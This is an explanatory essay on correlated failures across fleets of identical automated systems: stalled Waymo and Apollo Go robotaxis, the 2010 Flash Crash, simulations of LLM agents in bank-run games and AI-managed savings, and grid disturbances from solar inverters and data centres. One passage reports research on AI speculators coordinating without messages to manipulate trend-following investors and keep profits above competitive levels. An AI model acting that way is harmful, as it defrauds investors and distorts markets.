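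City officials gave a different account at a hearing in March 2026. They cited Waymo's own data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

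SFCTA reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had only 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. The figure must therefore count stops rather than cars, at nearly two stops per car. Waymo's numbers and the city's are compatible, and together they imply about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of the stops may have happened away from dark signals.

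When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue grows by the difference. In an invented example, a company has 1,200 cars and 60 remote staff, who each take about two minutes per request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, or 20 a minute across the fleet. About 40 of the staff are busy at any time, give or take six, and only about one request in 500 has to wait.

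Now suppose that a blackout makes each car send a request after every 15 minutes of driving. At first 80 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 50 a minute. The growth slows as more cars stop, because a stopped car sends no new requests, and it ends when 450 cars are still driving. Those cars send 30 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. The other 750 are stopped in the street. Each car now alternates between driving for 15 minutes and waiting for 25.

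The company keeps 40 of its 60 staff busy on an ordinary day, so it had ample spare capacity while the cars ran into trouble independently. To get through the blackout without a queue, it would have needed at least 160. Human backup looks cheap because one person can cover many cars, but that works only if the cars rarely need help at the same time.

Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 people on duty at any time for its whole fleet and that the system was overwhelmed that night, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The real queue may have been worse than the one in the example, where the number of stopped cars would rise from 750 to 900 if each request took three minutes instead of two. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than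 a staff shortage alone. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an answer from the remote staff would not have been enough to get those cars moving.

The same event overloaded the line that emergency services used to reach the company. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with it, while calls to 911 rose by 40%, according to a Fast Company investigation summarised by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that one caller waited 53 minutes on hold. The mayor resorted to texting Waymo's co-chief executive, writing at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

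Waymo told reporters at 4 p.m. that its service was still running, then paused it at 6 p.m. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. In the invented example, a pause would stop new requests, and the staff would clear the 750 stopped cars in 25 minutes. Cars that need a visit take far longer. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, said each stuck car took about 20 minutes on average, according to GSMinfo. At that rate, the 63 cars would have taken 21 hours of work.

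CBS News gave another explanation, which Waymo's post omitted. When the 5G phone network failed, the cars lost contact with their base. Most pulled over and parked, but some stopped in intersections to wait for instructions. Both explanations may be partly right, but they call for different remedies, because extra staff can't help a car they can't reach. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators were at fault for requiring one.

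Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by sending the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the update works, the queue may never form. However, it also removes some human checks from every car during the same blackout, so staff will be less likely to catch the mistake if the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction.

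### Wuhan, without a confirmed cause

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan and could not move. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were in the cars for nearly two hours. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and said nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

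The police blamed a "system failure", which could mean a problem with the driving software, a central server, the mobile network or an update. Caixin Global described the failure as only suspected, and the police were still investigating the next day. Baidu did not immediately reply to Reuters.

The pattern of stops gives a weak clue to the cause. In San Francisco a car could drive normally until it reached a dark signal, so the stops were spread over an afternoon and concentrated where the power was out. In Wuhan many cars stopped on one evening, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and Reuters reported no outside event that would explain it. That looks more like the loss of a service the cars shared, as when Google's safety filter failed for seven Gemini models at once. But Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, according to an AI-generated digest that accompanies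 Caixin Global's article. If only about 100 stopped, most of the fleet was unaffected, so the failure of a server that all the cars depended on is a less likely cause. The officer gave 100 as a minimum, so the true share could be much higher.

A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Gioino. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension also held back Baidu's competitors, although nobody had reported that their cars stopped in Wuhan. Regulators often can't tell at first whether a fault is limited to one company, so one fleet's failure can delay the others too.

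### Groups of cars in the same closed lanes

In Waymo's freeway incidents, the cars kept going when they should have stopped. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

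The clustering is evidence of a shared flaw. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly entering any roadworks it passes, and that 200 cars pass one site in a night. If the errors were independent, the chance of three or more cars entering that site would be less than one in 700,000. Even over 1,000 nights, it would probably never happen. When several cars make the same mistake at one place, it is more likely that the place is hard for all of them. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ, the proportion of versions that fail on an input, was much higher for that arrangement of cones than for most.

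Three explanations other than a shared flaw need ruling out. The cones may have been so badly placed that human drivers would have gone in too. One robotaxi may have followed another, as happened at the San Francisco on-ramp in April 2024. A dispatching system may have sent many more cars past that site than past others. Waymo blamed its software for the May entries, which fits a shared flaw better than bad cones. Some cars may still have been following others.

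If a site is hard for every car, the first car's mistake is a warning about the next. In the 2024 case, Waymo directed its other cars to different routes and roadside staff cleared the lanes within 30 minutes, The San Francisco Standard reported. Such a warning helps only if the company notices the first error and relays it before more cars arrive. Seven cars were in closed lanes on 18 May, so any warning evidently came too late for most of them.

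Waymo's board-level safety group decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The company began installing new software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise freeway roadworks better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure.

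Then in November three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, dates this to 5 November, while Waymo's later recall filing, 26E086, lists three cars on 9 November. These may be the same event or two separate ones. Popa also reports that on 6 November a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on another freeway.

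California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", CBS News reported. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

### One remedy for 4,488 cars

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Waymo can send the same software fix to every car, as it did in June, so a larger fleet adds little repair work. A carmaker that recalls a faulty brake, by contrast, has to get each owner to a garage.

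One of the November recalls concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It had no remedy yet for the errors involving closed freeway lanes, and it described the conditions that led to them as unusual.

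Updating every car in a fleet may not fix a shared fault if the fault was misdiagnosed. In late 2025 Waymo found that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. By the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) in December, all the affected cars had new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that software had worked, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place. Checking only that the cars had received the update would not have revealed these violations.

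Water on the road caused similar trouble. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and sent out a software update after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It later paused service in Atlanta when a car drove into a flooded street there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On 18 November, in heavy rain, Waymos in San Francisco blocked intersections, apparently because they could not drive through the water or avoided it. An update that corrects one shared error by making every car more cautious can create the opposite error in every car. The earlier fixes may have had this effect by making the cars more likely to stop at floodwater, although nobody has established that.

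Waymo responded to the rain faster than it had to the blackout. It says it tracked the storm in advance and cut the number of cars on the road before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. It could do this because the storm, unlike the substation fire, was forecast.

### Whether a stopped car is safe

Robotaxi companies can reply that their cars are designed to stop when unsure. Koopman confirms that this is the general practice, and it is usually sensible for one car on one street, since a confused human driver who keeps going can kill someone. Waymo also says that its cars cause far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and it reported no injuries or collisions in the freeway closures.

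Some independent evidence supports the safety claim. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in the previous year, but the company had also put more cars on the road. A CNN investigation found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human drivers while creating new ones, including disruption to emergency services (Maxwell, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, 2026).

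A night when hundreds of cars stand still, as in the blackout, hardly affects the average number of injury crashes per mile, because a stationary car drives no miles and seldom hits anyone. The statistic leaves out the harm to people such as the patient who waited 40 minutes for an ambulance, and to public workers. Gioino reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained at the March hearing that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars.

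Smith questions whether a stop in a traffic lane should count as safe. Under the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 system must be able to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition" without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for that condition. He argues that level 3 may be the more accurate description of a car that stops in a moving lane where a human driver would not and waits for remote staff. A driverless car at level 3 has nobody in the driving seat to take over, so the remote staff become part of the safety system, and safety depends partly on how many of them there are.

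A stoppage can also get worse with time. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. This can happen without a software error, because cars that work the same way will drain their batteries together when stuck in the same jam.

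Koopman asked what would have happened if the blackout had been an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. An earthquake could cut power, damage the phone network and fill the streets with rubble the cars have never encountered, while ambulances were trying to get through. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for companies and local officials to plan together for such an emergency, including the loss of communications and more requests than the remote staff can handle. A fleet could need this plan even if it usually had fewer crashes than human drivers.

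## Trading programs that react to one another's sales

Trading programs affect one another through the price. When one program sells, the price drops, and programs instructed to sell after a drop may then sell too. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, reactions of this kind helped push the main US stock index future down by more than 5% in under five minutes, and prices recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The programs had many different owners and none was a language model, so they did not need to be copies of one another to make a fall worse, only to react in similar ways.

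### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about Greek government debt had already driven prices down that afternoon. The crucial trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract worth about $55,000 whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of buy orders waiting in this market had fallen to less than half its early-morning level.

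At 2:32 a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a passage that the economist Donald Marron reprinted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the staff compared this with an earlier sale by the same investor, which had used manual trades and programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of the earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, while the new program sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes.

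The staff did not name the investor. The press widely identified it as the fund company Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading E-minis that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

At first there were enough buyers, including long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, also bought. They had soon bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they rarely let that surplus exceed three or four thousand. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce it, while trading nearly 140,000 in total.

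The investor's program set its pace by trading volume, so the extra trading made it sell faster. But high volume didn't mean there were many buyers, since the same contracts could change hands again and again. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands five times in the next minute. That would add five trades to the volume, and the program would respond by selling 0.45 of a contract more. At ten times, it would sell 0.9 of a contract more. At twelve times, each sale would lead to more than one further sale, and the program would speed up until it had nothing left to sell.

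From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 net. They were mostly selling to one another, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. The buy orders still waiting were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. According to findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010), investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while those who wanted to increase them had bought only about 50,000.

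The last part of the fall was the fastest. Duffy (2010), chairman of the company that runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, told the US Senate that the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. Sales of only 1,100 contracts caused that drop. The investor's program had been selling more than twice that many every minute.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted trading in E-minis for five seconds. The exchange calls this mechanism stop logic. It is triggered when the next trades would set off a run of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a given level (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to rise. The investor's program kept selling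 during the recovery until about 2:51.

A second crisis occurred in the stock market. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved unusually fast, so that staff could check whether the data were right. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some shares then sold at stub quotes, which are bids of a penny or so that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 values. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades.

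### Disputes over the cause

CME objected to the emphasis on one investor's program. It argued that the order was a legitimate hedge, made up about 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading, and went through mostly while prices were rising. The regulators' figures support the last point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But that was slightly more than the 30,000 contracts by which selling exceeded buying over the same period. Without those sales, buying and selling might have roughly balanced, if everyone else had behaved the same way.

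Andrei Kirilenko, then the CFTC's chief economist, and three colleagues examined individual accounts' trades on 6 May and the three days before. They found that high-frequency firms did not change how they traded when prices fell. They concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash, though their response to the heavy selling made prices more volatile. The firms' programs had traded the same way on 5 May without visible harm, so testing each program alone would probably have revealed nothing.

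Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he did not intend to complete, a practice called spoofing, and to keep moving them away from the current price. The orders made other traders think that many people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. On the day of the crash, his false orders made up a fifth or more of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. But he turned the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. He may have helped to scare off buyers that afternoon, though he probably did not cause the crash alone.

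These explanations are compatible, because a fall can depend on several conditions at once. Buyers were already scarce, a large seller ignored the price, and other programs resold what they had just bought. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of these conditions to test whether the fall needed it.

There is also some doubt about how much the five-second pause achieved. CME credited it with letting traders supply the buy orders that led to the recovery, in a part of its reply that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted. The timing fits, but this is a single case, and prices that had fallen so far for no new reason might have attracted buyers anyway. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Programs probably placed most of the orders that arrived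 during the pause, because five seconds is ample time for them to do so but very little for people.

### How a fall feeds on itself

A simple formula shows how much such reactions can add to a fall. Suppose that each 1% fall causes selling that moves the price down by a further g%. After a first fall of 1%, the price falls another g%, and that causes selling that lowers it by g²%, and so on. The sum 1 + g + g² + … equals 1/(1 − g) as long as g is less than 1, so

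total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

Suppose each round of selling lowers the price by g times the previous fall. If g is 0.5, a first fall of 1% grows to 2% in total. If g is 0.8, it grows to 5%, and the selling lasts longer. After the first fall and four rounds of selling, the price has completed 97% of its total fall when g is 0.5, but only 67% when g is 0.8. If g reaches 1, each round is as large as the one before, and the price keeps falling until the sellers run out, new buyers arrive or someone halts trading.

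The value of g depends on how much the programs sell after a 1% fall and on how far those sales move the price. In the Flash Crash, the effect of sales on the price rose steeply because so few buyers were left. In the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost a quarter of its value in a day, the amount that programs sold after a 1% fall was unusually large. Formulas known as portfolio insurance, which sold shares as prices fell, governed between $60 billion and $90 billion of investments at the time, according to figures cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli, an independent researcher, applied the same formula to AI agents that manage people's savings.

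Under a typical rule of this kind, an investor who has $100 and wants never to have less than $80 keeps three times the $20 difference, or $60, in shares. If share prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth $59.40 and the investor has $99.40. The difference is now $19.40, so the rule calls for $58.20 in shares, and the program sells $1.20 of them. If AI agents following this rule manage assets worth a tenth of the whole market, and selling 0.1% of all shares lowers the price by 0.5%, then a 1% fall makes the agents sell 0.12% of all shares. Those sales lower the price by 0.6%, so g is 0.6. It would reach 1 if the agents managed about 17% of the market, which Kohli calls the critical share.

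Other programs sell only once the price has fallen by a set amount. Suppose a group of such programs would push the price down by 5% if they all sold, and their thresholds are evenly spread between a 1% fall and an 11% fall. Within that range, each further 1% fall sets off a tenth of them, which lowers the price by another 0.5%, so g is 0.5. Bad news that takes 3.1% off the price then leads to a total fall of 5.2%.

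Now suppose that all the thresholds lie between 3% and 4%, because most owners accepted the same suggestion. News that takes 2.9% off the price sets off no selling, and g appears to be zero. News that takes 3.1% off sets off a tenth of the programs, whose sales deepen the fall to 3.6%. That sets off another 50% of the programs, and soon they have all sold and the total fall is 8.1%, because g is 5 between 3% and 4%.

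An analyst measuring how the programs reacted to smaller falls would have found no feedback. Copies of one language model could bunch selling thresholds together in this way if many investors asked them when to sell and followed the advice, although the investors' circumstances and the way they phrased the question would vary.

### Thirty copies and a run on a fund

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when their choices depend on one another's. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. Of the 50 investors, 30 could choose. Anyone who left received 1. Anyone who stayed received

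2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing and W is the number of investors who leave. The factor of 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay people who leave.

Leaving is better whatever the others do if θ is below 0.5, and staying is better whatever they do if θ is above about 0.77. In between, the right choice depends on the others. At θ = 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else leaves, 1 if 20 others leave, and less than 1 if more do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are then both stable outcomes, as in a bank run.

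The researchers tested two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Over 500,000 rounds, each learner kept its own record of what leaving and staying had paid. The learners ended up all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above, and repeated training runs gave the same result.

The learners did worse when the researchers made θ the probability that the fund would pay out. This didn't change the average return, so the best choice stayed the same. But whenever a learner stayed and received nothing, it lowered its estimate of what staying was worth. It experimented less as training went on, so it seldom corrected an estimate that was too low. Most learners came to leave even when staying would have paid more on average, and slower learning only delayed this.

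The second kind of investor was DeepSeek's R1 language model. The researchers ran 30 separate copies with the same instructions and set the randomness of their answers to zero. All the copies left when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.77. In between, they split. At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they expected the others to cooperate, while others left because they assumed the worst or that the rest would choose at random. The researchers attributed the split to tiny numerical differences between runs, which could change the model's reasoning because the problem had several defensible answers.

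The thirty learners, which had trained together in the same game but kept separate records, all acted alike, while the thirty language model agents disagreed despite having identical weights and instructions. A column in Mint attributed this disagreement to the structure of each agent's underlying algorithm, but all thirty agents had the same algorithm.

The copies agreed on a method more easily when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ. Every copy worked out a cut-off and expected the others to do the same. In one run, 14 stayed and 16 left because their estimates fell on different sides of the cut-off. Fewer copies left when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investing from the prompt.

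These results do not show that copies are safe in a real market. The copies decided once, without seeing anyone else leave. In a real run, investors can see others withdrawing, and a partial withdrawal could persuade the rest to follow. The researchers also used only one language model and ran each test with it three times. They inferred its beliefs from its written reasoning, which may not show how it reached its decisions. They recommend that regulators find out what kinds of AI systems investors use, and that markets keep safeguards, such as trading halts, that work with any kind.

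AI traders might also exploit feedback deliberately. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research, involving the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, that shows how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends. In general, a speculator can do this by buying early, waiting for the trend-followers to push the price up, and selling to them. A group can move the price further than one speculator can. The members need not communicate. Anand and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which learning programs kept profits above competitive levels without exchanging messages.

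### When the advice comes from a few models

Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Each agent uses a model from one of a few companies to assess 20 large US stocks, and follows separate automatic rules to limit the client's risk. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile. Three in ten cut their holdings by half when the client has lost 15%. The stock prices come from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, plus the effect of the agents' own trading.

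Kohli first calculated the effective number of independent opinions among the agents. In September 2026 one company accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide. Different companies' models also tend to produce similar views, and Kohli took the shared part to be 48% of the variation in each model's views. The client's own situation accounted for 40% of the variation in each agent's view. Together, the agents' views were as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients there were. Spreading clients evenly over an unlimited number of companies would raise the figure only to about 3.5, because the models' views would still be similar. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor.

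In the simulation, a market with two independent opinions did not crash more often, because the views mostly led agents to sell some stocks and buy others, which left the market as a whole about where it was. The views did make clients crowd into the same individual stocks. Market-wide falls came mainly from the automatic risk rules, which made many agents cut their total shareholdings at the same time. Agents that checked their clients' risk every day and traded immediately caused extreme falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser with the same views, which reviewed each client about once a month on a staggered schedule.

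Kohli measured extreme losses by the five-day fall from the agents' own trading that was exceeded 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. In a replay of the early 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the total fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of the slower 2008 crisis, the lowest point was slightly higher, because the agents sold early and bought again before the bottom.

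Feedback explained surprisingly little of this. Kohli assumed that each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which keeps chain reactions short. He forecast extreme losses with an index built from the agents' combined trading, market volatility and the price effect of sales. The index worked equally well with and without an estimate of g. The simulated falls were closer to a common-cause failure, with every agent's risk rule responding to the same rise in volatility. This result depends partly on the assumption about prices. When Kohli made the price fall in proportion to sales and gave every agent a risk rule, extreme losses more than tripled as the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%.

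Kohli then compared several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in extreme losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI companies instead of one dominant one | about 0% |
| Random noise in each agent's view of the market | from 0% to +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' trading on days when it is unusually heavy | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
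| Slower trades, the cap and different risk settings together | −63% |

The three most useful remedies change the rules and the timing of trades rather than the models. Combining them reduced extreme losses by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, because it keeps agents from all reacting to the same signal at once, as spreading the thresholds did in the earlier example. Trading more slowly worked best for rules that respond to losses.

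Mixing models did help when only one company's model was given a false, pessimistic view. In Kohli's test, prices fell by up to 1.05% if that company served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% if it served 10%. When every company's model received the false view, mixing models made almost no difference.

Kohli's agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, although their level of agreement comes from measurements of real ones. The simulation assigns risk rules independently of which company's model a client uses. If real agents chose their own thresholds, a client's risk settings would depend on its model, and mixing models might have a larger effect than it did in the simulation. The study has one author, and nobody has yet tested its conclusions against trading by real agents.

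### How much AI agents trade today

There is little public evidence on how widely investors use AI to trade, and Kohli notes that data on trading by AI agents do not yet exist at scale. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, which Kohli cites, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Someone who asks a chatbot about a share and then places the order still controls the trade, but if thousands of people ask the same question on the same day, their orders may be alike. Older kinds of automation are much larger. Investors had up to $2 trillion in strategies that adjust to volatility, and many of these sell automatically when it rises.

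No public investigation has firmly traced a market crash to copies of one language model, but such a link would be hard to find. Regulators took until 30 September to publish their main findings on the crash of 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, even though they had detailed records of who had traded. Those records would not show which model, if any, had advised each seller.

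## Safety settings and retries that all fire at the same moment

Until 2012, most small solar systems in Germany had to disconnect from the grid when its frequency reached 50.2 hertz. European grids run at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power stations supply more than customers use and falls when they supply less, so a solar system that switches off when the frequency is high helps correct the surplus. The rule made sense for a single system, but by the end of 2011 Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar panels, and much of that capacity would have switched off at the same frequency.

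The continental grid keeps about 3 gigawatts of reserve that responds automatically within seconds, enough to cover the sudden loss of two large nuclear reactors. If the frequency had drifted up to 50.2 hertz on a sunny afternoon, solar systems supplying far more than 3 gigawatts could have shut off at once. The small surplus would have become a large shortage, and if the frequency had then dropped to 49 hertz, automatic equipment would have started cutting off customers. If the grid had recovered, the solar systems could have reconnected at the same time and pushed the frequency back up.

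About 300,000 solar systems of 10 kilowatts each match the 3-gigawatt reserve. The rule became dangerous once there were more than roughly that many, even though the individual systems had not changed. The frequency had already passed 50.2 hertz in part of Germany in November 2006, when a disturbance split the European grid into three, but it was after ten at night and no solar panels were producing power.

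In 2012 the German government ordered a retrofit of about 315,000 systems. Technicians reset them to disconnect at different frequencies up to 51.5 hertz, or to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. If 13 gigawatts of systems had thresholds spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz, each rise of 0.1 hertz would disconnect 1 gigawatt, and the frequency would stop rising once enough systems had disconnected.

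### Solar plants in the Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a corridor of high-voltage lines in southern California. At 11:45 a.m. it caused a short circuit that lasted about 40 milliseconds. Solar plants over a wide area stopped supplying nearly 1,200 megawatts, even though the short circuit had not disconnected any of them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's large power networks, explains why in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

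Solar plants feed the grid through inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, causing inverters supplying about 700 megawatts to calculate a frequency of 57 hertz or less, although the grid's true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Their makers had set them to shut down within 10 milliseconds of a reading that low. One cycle at 60 hertz, the American standard, lasts nearly 17 milliseconds, so the inverters were acting on less than a full cycle.

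Many manufacturers chose this setting because they thought a NERC standard required it. A table in the standard listed an instantaneous shutdown at 57 hertz. NERC later recommended clarifying that the table showed when a plant may disconnect, not when it must.

Another 450 megawatts or so was lost from inverters that measured the grid correctly. They stopped supplying current because the voltage fell more than 10% below normal, the limit their makers had set, and they took about two minutes to return to full output. Inverters supplying about 100 megawatts more shut down for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

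The fire caused 15 faults that day, all roughly the same length and strength, but only four led to losses of solar power, ranging from 30 to 1,178 megawatts. An engineer who had watched the plants through one or two of the other faults would have seen nothing wrong. Once the grid's operators knew what to look for, they found seven more such losses over the next nine months.

The inverter makers proposed a short delay before inverters shut down for low frequency, so that a distorted wave would pass first. NERC also recommended that inverters that pause start again within five seconds, and it sent plant owners an alert about the settings. Similar losses continued after this advice. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes one during another California wildfire in October 2017, and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances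 in the Western Interconnection* lists four more in 2024, the largest involving 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power. The federal energy regulator, FERC, approved a mandatory standard for ride-through (staying connected through brief disturbances) only in 2025.

### Data centres that counted to three

Customers can also disconnect from the grid at the same time. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Most short circuits on power lines are brief, for instance when a branch brushes a wire, so utilities program their equipment to switch a line back on automatically after a fault. Here the equipment tried three times at each end of the line. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the fault and these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting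 42 to 66 milliseconds.

Data centres ride out a dip in the grid supply on batteries and normally return to grid power almost immediately. But in many of them, three dips within a minute trigger a switch to backup power that lasts until someone reconnects the data centre by hand. The slide deck *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The rule is a reasonable precaution for a single data centre, because repeated dips may mean that the supply is about to fail.

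At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand lost in total left the grid and did not return for hours. The utility's equipment had disconnected none of this demand. The loss raised voltage to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports voltage. The grid was not harmed, but NERC noted that grid planners had always prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of so much demand.

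It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another line in northern Virginia. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, 2,970 megawatts of data centre demand disconnected in response to the line fault. That loss raised the voltage, which made a second group, 1,099 megawatts, disconnect too, so a common cause had turned into feedback. PJM put the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind it had seen, and needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits.

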